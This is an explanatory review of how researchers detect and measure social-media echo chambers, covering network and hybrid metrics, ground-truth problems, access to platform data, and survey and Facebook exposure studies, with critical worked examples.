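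Villa and colleagues compared their results with a split based on mentions alone. Weights based on sentiment moved 6,297 users to the other group, and weights based on topics moved 6,920. Using both moved 32,226, or 82 per cent of all users, which the researchers describe as extremely high.

The jump is almost certainly an accident of naming, because the program assigns the names A and B arbitrarily. Before the change, group A had 19,096 members and group B had 20,240. With the combined weights, the sizes were exactly reversed. If the names had been swapped back, 7,110 users would have moved, about 18 per cent, which is close to the other two results. Once the names match, no new split into two groups can move more than half the users.

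The weights also treat similar sentiment as similar stance, so a user who is furious about lockdowns and one who is furious at people for ignoring them would get a heavy edge between them. The topic formula can also make users with nothing in common look similar. If there are 20 topics and two users each write about a single, different one, they differ on only two topics and get 18 of the 20 possible points. Sentiment also dominates the weights, since it can add up to 60 points and topics at most 30.

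Any pair of users with enough mentions between them gets an edge, whatever the tone. The approach assumes that a mention indicates a tie and that similar writing indicates a stronger one. Two opponents who insult each other in equally angry posts could therefore have one of the strongest ties in the graph.

### Scoring communities for agreement and separation

Morini and colleagues keep opinion and contact as two separate numbers for each community. Purity is the share of members who have the community's most common opinion. Conductance is again the number of edges leaving the group divided by its members' total degree. Subtracting one from the other gives a risk score:

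$$\text{risk} = \text{purity} - \text{conductance}$$

If all the members of one of the two triangles agree, its purity is 1 and its conductance is 1/7, so its risk is 6/7, or about 0.86. Morini and colleagues then rescale the score to run from 0 to 1.

They applied the method to Reddit discussions from January 2017 to July 2019, in four steps:

1. They chose support for Trump as the controversy and looked at three topics: gun control, discrimination against minorities, and politics in general. For each topic, they selected forums with different points of view.
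2. They trained the language model BERT to distinguish posts in pro-Trump forums from posts in anti-Trump ones. They then averaged its predictions over each user's posts and labelled the user as pro-Trump, anti-Trump or neutral.
3. They connected users who had replied to each other, with a separate network for each half-year.
4. They found communities with Eva, an algorithm that looks for both high modularity and high purity.

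Morini and colleagues counted a community as an echo chamber if its purity was at least 0.7 and its conductance was at most 0.5. They say that the conductance limit keeps more than half of a community's edges inside it, but the limit is looser than that because conductance counts each internal edge twice, once for each of the two members it connects. For example, a triangle with five edges to outsiders has a conductance of 5/11, or about 0.45, so it meets the limit even though five of its eight edges lead outside.

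On average, 6.7 per cent of users were in echo chambers on gun control, 23.3 per cent on politics and 53.8 per cent on discrimination. All the echo chambers on politics were anti-Trump, while about 85 per cent of people in echo chambers on discrimination were in pro-Trump ones. Neutral users never formed an echo chamber. Most people in an echo chamber were still in one with the same leaning in the next half-year, and those who left never moved to a community with the opposite majority.

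Morini and colleagues found echo chambers on Reddit, where Cinelli and colleagues had found none. Morini's team suggests that an earlier Reddit study missed them because it looked at the network as a whole. That cannot fully explain the difference, since Cinelli and colleagues also examined communities. The choice of forums probably matters too, because Morini's team put forums from opposing sides into one network, which let them see a split between the two sides. The drawback is that people in the same forum reply to each other and may also pick up its vocabulary, which the language model could misclassify as a shared opinion.

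The two methods also disagree about a platform where everyone has the same opinion. If all six users in the example agree, each triangle still has a risk of 6/7, but Cinelli and colleagues' method finds no echo chamber, and neither does JECHO. Someone who thinks an echo chamber can exist without local opponents will prefer the risk score. But high purity is weak evidence of an echo chamber when one opinion dominates. If 90 per cent of users support Trump, a large group chosen at random will have a purity of about 0.9, well above the limit. Comparing a group's purity with the share of each opinion in the whole network would help correct for this.

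An edge in this method assumes only contact, so a group whose members constantly argue with outsiders looks open, as it does to JECHO.

### Grouping users by the topics they share

In *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion*, Goel, Sahnan and colleagues (2023) built groups from shared topics and then studied how content spread through hateful posts and users. They used data on 97,349 Reddit users, 29,066 Gab users and 6.7 million Twitter users. A language model turned each post into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar posts into topics. Users who repeatedly posted in several of the same topics formed a candidate echo chamber. The researchers merged candidates whose members or topics overlapped heavily.

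They rated users with three existing hate-speech classifiers and calculated how homogeneous each group was:

$$\text{homogeneity} = \frac{|H - N|}{H + N}$$

H is the number of members with at least two hateful posts and N is the number of other members. On Gab, almost all echo chambers were homogeneous and hateful, while those on Reddit ranged from very mixed to very homogeneous. On Reddit, 58 per cent of the people who joined a discussion started by an echo chamber member also belonged to an echo chamber, compared with 40 per cent when a non-member started it.

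This does not necessarily contradict Cinelli and colleagues, who found no echo chambers on Gab, because the two studies measured different things. Goel and colleagues do not require an opposing camp, so a platform with one dominant opinion can be full of echo chambers by their definition. Their homogeneity score also measures whether members are similarly hateful, not whether they agree, so a group of racists and people who send them abuse could get the maximum score of 1.

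Some groups probably also contain people with different ideologies. Goel and colleagues assume that similar posts express the same views, and they checked this by reading posts from a sample of topics. But embeddings can place opposing statements close together, as the pineapple pizza example shows. People on both sides of the abortion debate who keep posting on the same few topics could therefore be grouped into one "echo chamber". The rule for forming groups also does not limit contact with outsiders.

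How much people post could explain part of the link between hate and echo chambers. Users counted as highly hateful once they had written five hateful posts, regardless of their total number of posts. People who post a lot have more chances to reach five and to post repeatedly in several topics. The researchers found that hatefulness had little to do with follower numbers or account age, but neither measures how much someone posts.

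For the spread of content, an edge represented a reply on Reddit and a repost or quotation on Twitter and Gab. Quotations are a problem if an edge is supposed to show support, since people often quote a post to attack it.

### Learning embeddings from posts and reposts

The methods described so far combine opinions and links with a formula the researchers chose. A graph neural network can instead learn how to combine them. In *Quantifying the Echo Chamber Effect*, Alatawi, Sheth and Liu (2023) introduced EchoGAE, which produces one embedding per user from both posts and reposts.

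The program first averages the embeddings of up to 200 of a user's own posts. It then passes these averages through two layers of a neural network. Each layer mixes a user's numbers with those of the user's neighbours and transforms the result, so after two layers an embedding also reflects the posts of neighbours' neighbours. Finally, the program tries to reconstruct the repost graph from the embeddings alone. It estimates the probability of an edge between users u and v as

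$$\hat{A}_{uv} = \sigma(z_u \cdot z_v)$$

where z is a user's embedding and σ turns the product into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network until the estimates fit the real edges as well as possible. This needs no labels for anyone's opinions, but it assumes that a repost is an endorsement.

The researchers found communities in the repost graph with Louvain and then measured distances between the embeddings. For each user, λ is the average distance to the other members of the same community, and Δ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other community. The Echo Chamber Score of a community is the average over its members of

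$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta - \lambda}{\max(\Delta, \lambda)}\right)$$

The score is 0.75 if members are twice as far from the nearest other community as from each other, and 0.5 if the distances are equal. A topic's score is the average over its communities. Alatawi and colleagues calculated it for four Twitter topics from 2022, with and without the text of posts.

| Topic | Users in each community | Score with text | Score without text |
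|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 3,984 and 2,582 | 0.714 | 0.571 |
| Abortion | 3,933 and 1,154 | 0.626 | 0.550 |
| Super Bowl | 5,398, 39 and 23 | 0.485 | 0.438 |
| SXSW festival | 1,532, 717, 85, 54, 34 and 14 | 0.465 | 0.464 |

Including the text clearly helped. It raised the scores of the two political topics much more than the festival's, which hardly changed. Without the text, the gap between gun control and the festival was less than half as large.

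The comparison between topics is less convincing than it looks, because every community counts equally, whatever its size. Two communities with a total of 62 users determine two thirds of the Super Bowl score, although 99 per cent of users are in the third community. The score is also partly circular, because Louvain groups users who have many repost edges among them, and EchoGAE gives users similar embeddings for much the same reason. Some separation is therefore likely even if the members of different communities hold the same opinions.

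Results for individual communities also depend on the method. On gun control, Alatawi and colleagues found a slightly stronger echo chamber among opponents of guns (0.739) than among supporters (0.676). Yet Ghafouri and colleagues, including Alatawi, found the Republican side more uniform. They built their embeddings from text alone, and their measure of uniformity left out distance from the other side, which they assessed separately with a classifier. Either difference could have changed the ranking, so neither result establishes which side was more closed.

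Alatawi and colleagues tested whether the distances could predict users' leanings, as estimated from the news outlets they shared. The average error was between 0.28 and 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. A simple model that started with the leanings of a tenth of the labelled users and averaged them through the graph had a lower error on every topic.

### Inferring echo chambers from cascades

A repost graph records who reposted whom, but not what the posts said. The method in *Cascade-based Echo Chamber Detection* (Minici, Cinus and colleagues, 2022) also uses the polarity of each post, from −1 for one side to 1 for the other. It requires a graph of follows and a list of who reposted each post as well, and finds the communities that would best explain both the follows and the reposts.

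Every community c has a polarity η, also between −1 and 1. A value near either end means an echo chamber, and a value near 0 means an ordinary social community. Each user also has two levels of involvement in each community, θ for spreading partisan content and φ for social contact. The probability that a post spreads to a set of users D through community c is

$$P(D \mid c) = \max(0,\, p\,\eta_c)\prod_{u \in D}\theta_{c,u}$$

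Suppose an echo chamber has a polarity of 0.9. For a post with a polarity of 0.8, the first factor is 0.72. For a post with a polarity of −0.8, it is 0, so the model does not allow the post to spread there at all. The probability that community c produces a follow between users u and v is

$$P(u,v \mid c) = |\eta_c|\,\theta_{c,u}\theta_{c,v} + (1-|\eta_c|)\,\phi_{c,u}\phi_{c,v}$$

People can follow each other because they share a cause or are friends, and the method estimates which explanation fits better. It starts with random values, estimates which community best explains each follow and repost, adjusts the values to make the data more likely, and repeats the last two steps. A graph neural network calculates the levels of involvement from the follow graph.

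Long cascades are difficult to model because the product of many small probabilities is close to zero. Minici and colleagues therefore replace each cascade with all the pairs of users who shared the post. This works, but it is slow for popular posts, since 100 users make 4,950 pairs.

They tested the method on Twitter debates about Brexit, the 2016 Italian constitutional referendum, and vaccination in Italy, using the data of Cossard and colleagues. They allowed up to eight communities, but the method left some empty. It found two echo chambers in each debate. In the vaccination debate it also found two social communities. One contained major news outlets, and the other consisted of users who seemed to support vaccination but had spread little content in favour of it. Cossard and colleagues had used only the repost graph and sorted most users into sceptics and advocates. The new method improves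 on this, because a news agency that both sides repost does not belong in either camp.

The researchers checked the communities with Morini and colleagues' two measures, and the echo chambers had high purity and low conductance. Purity was calculated from the polarity of the posts that members had shared, and conductance from the graph. The method had already used both the polarity and the graph to form the communities, so this is weak confirmation. The researchers also chose settings that favoured echo chambers, because they expected to find them in such debates.

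A better test used about 100 users per debate whose opinions the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers gave the method data on whom these users followed but not on what they reposted. It still predicted each user's side well, scoring 0.91 to 0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method can therefore infer opinions from follows, but this does not show that the groups are closed.

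The method assumes that a repost is an endorsement and that posts reach users through the accounts they follow. Some users had reposted content that nobody they followed had shared, so the researchers added the missing links to the follow graph. These users may have found the posts through a search or a recommendation, so the change can misrepresent exposure from outside their network as a social tie.

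Cascades come closer to measuring distrust than edge counts do, because they show which content a group does not share. But the model does not distinguish between members who didn't share an opposing post because they disbelieved it, because they disagreed with it, or because they never saw it.

Zero-shot classification could now replace the separate text classifier that Minici and colleagues had to train for each debate. But their method accepts only partisan posts and does not model how neutral ones spread. If a language model assigns a side to neutral news reports, the method could misclassify a social community as an echo chamber.

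JECHO represents each user's opinion with a single number. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues suggest adding embeddings from language models so that JECHO could find groups that are closed on one topic but not on others.

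## How the detectors compare and what they are checked against

Researchers usually test a detector on data they collected themselves, so published scores are hard to compare. Impiccichè and Viviani compared 12 metrics on the same ten debates, six from Twitter and four from Reddit. They chose metrics that work for any topic, rely on features that both platforms share, and need no outside information such as ratings of news outlets. They conclude that metrics based only on the network work for Twitter reposts but not for Reddit, where hybrid metrics, which also use text, do better. The evidence on reposts is reasonable, but the conclusion about hybrid metrics depends on their untested assumption that the Reddit debates contain echo chambers.

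### Network metrics on Twitter and Reddit

Five of the Twitter graphs show reposts and come from Garimella and colleagues, who had labelled three of the debates controversial and two uncontroversial. The sixth shows mentions in posts about vaccination. For Reddit, Impiccichè and Viviani collected the top 1,000 posts, with their comments, from each of nine forums on gun control, discrimination against minorities, politics and vaccination. They connected users who had replied to each other, then used METIS to divide every graph in two.

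Seven of the metrics use only the network. Two are random walk controversy (RWC) and Guerra and colleagues' boundary score. The other five are:

- Authoritative RWC, which starts every walk at a prominent account.
- Displacement RWC, which uses walks of a fixed length and measures how rarely they change sides.
- Dipole moment, which gives the best-connected 5 per cent of users a value of 1 on one side and −1 on the other, spreads these values through the network, and measures the gap between the positive and negative averages. The score is lower if the two camps differ in size.
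- Betweenness controversy, which is high if edges between the sides differ from other edges in how many shortest paths run along them.
- Embedding controversy, which draws the network as a map and compares distances within the sides to distances between them.

The table gives four of the seven scores.

| Debate | Label | RWC | Authoritative RWC | Embedding | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
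| #beefban, reposts | Controversial | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| #gunsense, reposts | Controversial | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| #ukraine, reposts | Controversial | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| #ultralive (a music festival), reposts | Uncontroversial | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| #nationalkissingday, reposts | Uncontroversial | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Vaccination, Twitter mentions | None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
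| Discrimination, Reddit replies | None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Politics, Reddit replies | None | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Gun control, Reddit replies | None | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Vaccination, Reddit replies | None | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Six of the seven metrics ranked all three controversial hashtags above both uncontroversial ones. Authoritative RWC, the exception, scored the uncontroversial #nationalkissingday higher than #beefban and #ukraine. These results are limited evidence that the metrics work, because a metric that ordered the five graphs at random would get this right one time in ten, and all the metrics were tested on the same five graphs. Those graphs also come from the work that introduced RWC and the embedding and betweenness scores.

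Impiccichè and Viviani do not give a cut-off above which a debate counts as controversial. If the cut-off for RWC were the midpoint between the two labelled groups, about 0.72, the vaccination mentions (0.65) would be in the same class as the music festival (0.63). They also did not compare any of the scores with those of shuffled networks, so part of the festival's score may be due to chance.

On Reddit, RWC was lower than for either uncontroversial hashtag. Impiccichè and Viviani argue that network metrics treat an edge as a sign of agreement, whereas a reply on Reddit may be a rebuttal. People with opposing views can easily meet in the same thread, so a reply graph has many edges between the two sides. This explanation is plausible and fits Conover and colleagues' results for mentions on Twitter. But RWC would also be low if the Reddit users did not form closed groups. Betweenness scores,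 by contrast, were higher on Reddit, at 0.10 to 0.21, than on Twitter, where no graph scored above about 0.10.

### Adding sentiment and topics to the network

The four Reddit debates and the vaccination mentions on Twitter came with text. For these five debates, Impiccichè and Viviani also tried Villa and colleagues' edge weights, which are based on similarity in sentiment, topics, or both. The table shows the effect on RWC.

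| Debate | Interactions only | With sentiment | With topics | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control, Reddit | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Discrimination, Reddit | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Politics, Reddit | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Vaccination, Reddit | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Vaccination, Twitter | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

RWC rose across all graphs. Impiccichè and Viviani report the same of the other network metrics, but some of them fell. With sentiment weights, the dipole moment of the Reddit vaccination debate dropped from 0.25 to 0.01, and the betweenness score for politics dropped from 0.14 to 0.02.

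The weights themselves also cause part of the rise in RWC. In the network of two triangles joined by one edge, with users 1 and 6 as the prominent accounts, RWC is 0.71 when all edges have equal weight. If the members of each triangle write alike, so that edges inside the triangles get twice the weight of the edge between them, and the walk follows each edge in proportion to its weight, RWC rises to 0.80. Nobody has gained or lost a contact. METIS adds to the effect because it avoids cutting heavy edges.

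A higher score therefore does not show that a detector is better. It would help to know how much the scores rise when the text is shuffled among users, or when the topic has no opposing sides. Even with both kinds of text, the highest RWC on Reddit was 0.60, below the music festival's score without text.

### Do hybrid metrics work better?

Three of the remaining metrics use only sentiment. The simplest divides the number of positive texts by the number of negative ones, and gave scores from 0.57 for gun control to 0.95 for discrimination and both vaccination debates. The second divides the smaller of these numbers by the larger, and gave identical results because negative texts outnumbered positive ones in every debate. The third multiplies the first score by the share of texts that are not neutral. That share was only about 40 per cent, so the scores were between 0.23 and 0.40. All three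 metrics assume that a balance of positive and negative wording indicates a controversy. But if festival-goers posted as many texts praising the music as complaining about the queues, they would score 1 on the first two metrics.

The last two metrics are hybrids. The Zarate polarization index uses embeddings of posts by prominent users on each side. It divides the sum of these users' distances from their own side's centre by the sum of their distances from the centre of the whole group, then subtracts the result from 1. A score near 0 means that the sides write alike. The other hybrid, Morini and colleagues' risk score, is purity minus conductance. Impiccichè and Viviani report it for the two largest communities in each debate.

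| Debate | Zarate index | Risk, first community | Risk, second community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control, Reddit | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Discrimination, Reddit | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Politics, Reddit | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Vaccination, Reddit | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Vaccination, Twitter | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Impiccichè and Viviani conclude that both metrics are effective on both platforms. But the only two debates labelled uncontroversial were repost graphs without text, so the researchers could not run the hybrid metrics on them. The study therefore does not show that either metric would give a low score to an uncontroversial debate, such as one about a music festival. A program that always returned 0.77 would have matched the Zarate index to within 0.02 on all five debates.

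The narrow range of scores is suspicious. A score of 0.75 means that the users' total distance from their own side's centre is a quarter of their total distance from the overall centre. For the scores to be accurate, five debates on different subjects and platforms would all have to be split very cleanly and to almost the same degree. That is possible, but the index may also barely vary with the debate. EchoGAE, another hybrid method, had a better test, which included the Super Bowl and the SXSW festival.

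The risk score varies more, but its results are difficult to interpret. The researchers had no opinion labels for Reddit users, so they clustered the texts with k-means and used each user's cluster as the label. Purity therefore measures whether the members of a community write alike, which could reflect a shared subject or vocabulary rather than a shared opinion. The Eva algorithm also selects for purity when forming the communities, so some of the measured purity comes from the method itself.

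The scale is also unclear, because purity minus conductance can be negative but Impiccichè and Viviani give the range as 0 to 1. If they mapped the range from −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1, the score of 0.54 for gun control means that purity exceeded conductance by only 0.08. In that case, neither gun control community would qualify as an echo chamber under Morini and colleagues' limits, which require purity of at least 0.7 and conductance of at most 0.5, and therefore a difference of at least 0.2.

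The Reddit vaccination debate shows that how researchers interpret the scores depends on what they expect to find. It had the lowest RWC of all ten debates but the highest risk scores on Reddit, and all its users came from one forum, *debatevaccines*. RWC missed echo chambers if the forum contains them, but the risk scores gave a false alarm if the forum is a place where both sides argue. Impiccichè and Viviani treat the low network scores as failures and the high hybrid scores as successes because they selected forums known to be highly polarized. A researcher who started from Cinelli and colleagues' finding of no echo chambers on Reddit could draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

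### What serves as ground truth

To decide between these interpretations, researchers would need ground truth, meaning reliable labels for who is in an echo chamber. None of the detectors described so far had such labels, so researchers checked the detectors against something easier to obtain.

| Ground truth | Example | What good results show | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags labelled controversial or not | Garimella and colleagues | The score separates disputes from other topics | That either side is closed, and who belongs to it |
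| Forums with a known position | Morini and colleagues | A program can tell which side's forum a post came from | That users agree with the forum they post in |
| Users whose opinions researchers labelled by hand | Minici and colleagues | The method can infer opinions | That people with the same opinion form a closed group |
| Groups hidden in artificial networks | Bexeit and colleagues | The search finds the kind of group it is designed to find | That real echo chambers look like this |
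| Simulated opinions | Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | The method finds like-minded, isolated groups | That such groups exist on the real platform |
| Contact with suspended users | Bexeit and colleagues | The group has more contact with suspended users | That this contact comes from an echo chamber and not from high activity |

A hashtag label applies to a whole topic, so a detector could put the wrong people on each side of the argument about India's beef ban and still be scored as correct for calling #beefban controversial. Garimella and colleagues' 20 hashtags have become a standard test set, and Salloum and colleagues, Emamgholizadeh and colleagues, and Impiccichè and Viviani have all reused some or all of them. Repeated success on these hashtags is weaker evidence than success on new ones, because researchers can learn which controversy scores work well on them.

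Forum names are even less reliable as labels for users' opinions. Impiccichè and Viviani's gun control data include *antiwar*, which, judging by its name, is about a different subject. A program that separated its users from those of *gunpolitics* might have detected a difference in subject rather than opinion. For discrimination, they used *racism* and *againsthatesubreddits*, and people opposed to racism could easily make up most of both. Even when two forums clearly take opposite sides, some people visit the other side's forum to argue. Labelling these visitors by forum would hide the contact between sides that an echo chamber is supposed to lack.

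Simulations have the advantage that the researcher knows everyone's opinion. The drawback is that the simulated people behave as the researcher's formula dictates. Wang and colleagues give a typical rule for how a belief b changes after a person sees a feed with an average position of μ:

$$b(t+1) = b(t) + \eta\,(\mu(t) - b(t))$$

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how easily a person is influenced. Suppose someone with a belief of 0.8 sees a feed that averages −0.8. If η is 0.1, the belief falls to 0.64. The same η applies whoever wrote the posts, so opposing views always have some effect unless η is 0. To represent the gap in trust that Nguyen describes, a simulation would need a different η for each source. With a single η per person, it can test whether a detector finds isolated groups but not whether it finds distrustful ones.

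Wang and colleagues suggest using simulations to stress-test metrics across several platforms, and they describe newer simulations in which language models write the users' posts. These could provide text for hybrid detectors and a known answer to check their results against. But Wang and colleagues warn that the models' behaviour is uncertain and that large networks are expensive to simulate. Realistic text also would not make the simulations' rules for who trusts whom more realistic.

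### Definitions that the metrics do not measure

Better labels would not be enough if a metric measured something other than what the definition describes. Wang and colleagues try to resolve this mismatch in their survey, but their own work shows how hard that is. Their formal definition concerns a single user, whose contacts must all hold similar beliefs and supply the user's whole feed, while many of the network metrics they recommend describe how a graph divides.

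The two can easily conflict. Suppose the two triangles hold opposite opinions and two contacts are enough to meet the definition. Users 1 and 2 are then in an echo chamber if their feeds come only from their contacts, but user 3 is not, because one of user 3's contacts holds the opposite opinion. RWC gives one score for the whole network, so it does not distinguish between these users. If all six users instead agree and are all connected to one another, everyone can meet the definition, but there is no division for RWC or modularity to measure.

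Wang and colleagues also propose an isolation index for a single user:

$$II = |\mu - b| + \alpha \operatorname{Var}(v)$$

Here v stands for the positions of the posts in the feed, μ is their average, and α sets how much their variety counts. Despite the name, a low value means the user is isolated. For a vaccine sceptic with a belief of −0.8 who sees only posts at −0.8, the index is 0. If half the posts are at 0.8 instead, the index is 0.8 + 0.64α. The user then counts as much less isolated, even if they read the opposing posts only to mock them.

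The survey rates how well each family of metrics diagnoses four types of isolation. RWC, modularity and homophily measures get the top rating for structural isolation, or separation within the network. They get the lowest rating for narrow content and for cognitive isolation, which includes a loss of openness to other views and is the closest of the four types to distrust. The only family with the top rating for cognitive isolation measures how little a user's recommended content changes over time. This seems a poor fit, since someone whose feed is full of cooking videos every week may still be open to other views. The ratings are the surveyors' qualitative judgements and are not based on a test of the metrics.

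Wang and colleagues' treatment of Reddit has a similar problem. Their summary table lists the evidence for echo chambers there as weak or absent and cites Impiccichè and Viviani, whose hybrid metrics had suggested the opposite. In the text, they attribute the low network scores to how people interact on Reddit rather than to a lack of ideological clustering. They advise researchers to report several complementary indicators because no single metric works on every platform. This is sensible because it shows when a conclusion depends on the choice of metric, but it doesn't establish which metric is right.

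### Access to platform data

Testing the survey's definition would require users' feeds, which a collection of public posts does not contain. Researchers have also lost easy access to many of the public posts. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), companies design their data interfaces (APIs) mainly for commercial use, and Twitter's interface for academics was a notable exception. *can we fix access to platform data* notes that Twitter became overrepresented in social media research because its free access was so generous. Boutopoulou (2026) writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online* that Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year.

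Without this access, older studies are difficult to repeat or extend. Garimella and colleagues' graphs are still available, but the posts are not, so Impiccichè and Viviani had no text for the uncontroversial hashtags. Morini and colleagues' public data are mainly edges and user labels. Impiccichè and Viviani therefore collected new Reddit posts on the same themes from different users. If their results differ from the original study's, the cause could be the users, the forums or the method.

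The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to give researchers access to data. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists X, Meta and TikTok among the companies covered and reports that the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, on how data access under the act works in practice. Article 40(12) covers public data. Each platform has its own application process, and platforms dispute what counts as public. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, and national regulators vet the applications. Applicants must work at an academic institution, though not necessarily in the EU, and have no commercial interests.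 They must also meet data protection and security standards, show that they cannot get the data any other way, and study a "systemic risk" to the EU. Peers notes that these risks include harm to civic discourse and elections, so a study of echo chambers could qualify. The Irish regulator is responsible for most decisions. At the time of Weller's talk, regulators had not approved any application for non-public data.

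Access to public data would be enough for most of the detectors described so far. It could supply reposts, replies and text for ordinary topics as well as controversial ones, a comparison that Impiccichè and Viviani's hybrid metrics lacked. Non-public data could include records of how users interact with a platform and the results of its internal experiments, which would help researchers separate what people saw from what they chose to share. Comparing platforms will remain laborious because researchers must apply to each one separately. Wang and colleagues add that it is difficult to link one person's accounts on different platforms, so even researchers with access to both X and Reddit might not be able to tell whether someone in a closed group on one sees opposing views on the other.

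## What surveys, browsing records and altered feeds show

Suppose a user reads 100 political posts in a week, 60 from allies and 40 from opponents, and reposts five, all from allies. The user looks completely closed off in a repost graph but fairly open in a record of what appeared on the screen. Researchers use surveys, browsing records and platform logs to try to capture what people read and watch, including what they never repost. In experiments, they change what people see and measure whether their opinions change. The results of both kinds of study often differ from those of the detectors on how closed off people are and how much it matters.

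### Results that follow the method

*Echo Chambers on Social Media: A Systematic Review of the Literature* (Terren and Borge-Bravo, 2021) compared 55 studies of whether echo chambers exist on social media. The studies that found clear evidence of them all used digital traces, such as posts, follows and reposts, while those that found no evidence all relied on what people reported about themselves.

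*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies, 85 of which used computational analysis of platform data. Of the 129 studies, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Studies of homophily tended to find echo chambers, while studies of what people are exposed to, especially across all the media they use, tended not to. The divide is less clear than in the first review because some of the evidence against echo chambers also comes from platform data, including several studies of Reddit.

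The 76 studies do not outweigh the 26 simply because there are more of them. Hartmann and colleagues describe the 76 as showing that users cluster by shared attitudes (homophily), which is weaker than showing that they are in echo chambers. Their section on counter-evidence also includes experiments on whether exposure changes opinions, which is a different question from whether echo chambers exist. They acknowledge that negative results may also be harder to publish. They found hardly any studies that used Nguyen's definition, so neither group provides much evidence about distrust.

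Each method records something different.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repost graph | Public endorsement on one platform | Posts that people read but do not share, and all other media |
| Survey | The whole media diet, as people remember it | Exposure that people forget or misjudge |
| Browsing records | Websites that people open | Posts inside apps, television and conversation |
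| Exposure logs | Posts that one platform shows to a user | Other media, and whether the user believes the posts |
| Feed experiment | The average effect of a change over weeks or months | The effects of years of use |

The methods also study different people. A typical graph study selects users who post about one dispute, whereas a survey samples a whole population, including many people who never post about politics. A few thousand vaccine campaigners could form a tight echo chamber without visibly changing the results of a national survey.

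### Surveys of the whole media diet

In *The echo chamber is overstated*, Dubois and Blank (2018) agree with the Reuters Institute that studies of a single platform cannot show whether a person is in an echo chamber. They used a January 2017 survey of 2,000 internet users in the United Kingdom, weighted to match the population by age, gender and region. Google paid for the data collection.

Because people tend to overestimate how often they encounter opposing views, Dubois and Blank used five measures of being in an echo chamber, which also covered what people do to avoid one, such as checking facts elsewhere. People who were interested in politics or used many kinds of media were less likely to be in an echo chamber. The University of Oxford's press release *Social media and internet not cause of political polarisation (new research suggests)* estimates that about 8 per cent of the population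 is at risk.

This 8 per cent is the share of people with two risk factors, a lack of interest in politics and reliance on a single medium for political news, not the share who are in echo chambers. The survey measures media diversity by the number of media someone uses, so a person who gets the same message from a partisan newspaper, a radio host and a website counts as having a diverse diet. The devoted talk-radio listeners in Jamieson and Cappella's original study were probably interested in politics, which would exclude them from the group at risk. The survey is much better evidence that most people use several sources than that only 8 per cent could be in an echo chamber.

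The result on political interest also seems to contradict the platform studies. Hartmann and colleagues point out that in several of these, more engaged users were more likely to be in echo chambers. Both findings could be true of the same people, who may share only partisan posts on Twitter but also read several newspapers.

Other estimates are similarly low. The Renew Democracy Initiative, a US advocacy group, cites an estimate by Reuters researchers that about 5 per cent of internet users across seven countries are in echo chambers, and closer to 10 per cent in the United States. These percentages would still amount to millions of people.

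### Browsing records and linked accounts

Browsing records avoid errors of memory. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) write that earlier studies of web traffic suggest relatively few Americans have heavily skewed information diets. Nyhan adds on his website that many Americans follow politics only at critical moments or hardly at all. These people may avoid partisan echo chambers because they read little about politics.

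But browsing records don't cover everything a person reads. The browsing datasets in Hartmann and colleagues' review came from desktop and laptop computers or from a browser toolbar, so they would miss a feed read on a phone. They also don't show why someone opened an article.

Researchers can also link survey answers to social media accounts, so they don't have to guess people's politics from their posts. Eady, Nagler and colleagues did this with Twitter data in *How Many People Live in Political Bubbles on Social Media?* (2019). Hartmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence against echo chambers because it found considerable overlap between the most liberal and most conservative users. They also cite it among studies that found a small echo chamber effect for Republicans and none for Democrats. Both descriptions can be true, since there can be considerable overlap on average even if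 the parties differ, but this makes it hard to classify such studies as evidence for or against echo chambers.

### What Facebook showed its users

Platform logs give the most direct evidence of exposure, but only the platform has them. Dubois and Blank summarize an early Facebook study by Bakshy and colleagues (2015) as finding that people may see a mix of political news but are more likely to click on stories that match their views. Nyhan and colleagues object that the study covered only the small minority of active US users who described themselves as liberal or conservative on their profiles.

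Nyhan and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta employees, analysed the feeds of all active adult Facebook users in the United States from June to September 2020. A Facebook program estimated each user's political leaning from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The researchers treated users above 0.5 as conservative and the rest as liberal. Friends, pages and groups counted as liberal at 0.4 or below and conservative at 0.6 or above. The researchers called a source "like-minded" if it was on the user's side and "cross-cutting" if it was on the other.

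The median user got 50.4 per cent of the posts in their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from cross-cutting ones. For 20.6 per cent of users, more than three quarters of posts came from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed, and news 6.7 per cent.

About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of what they saw on Facebook from like-minded sources. That would be about 48 million of its 231 million monthly users in the United States. For political posts alone, the share was 29 per cent. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that these figures do not support the worst fears about echo chambers, but they also stress that people see far more from their own side than from the other.

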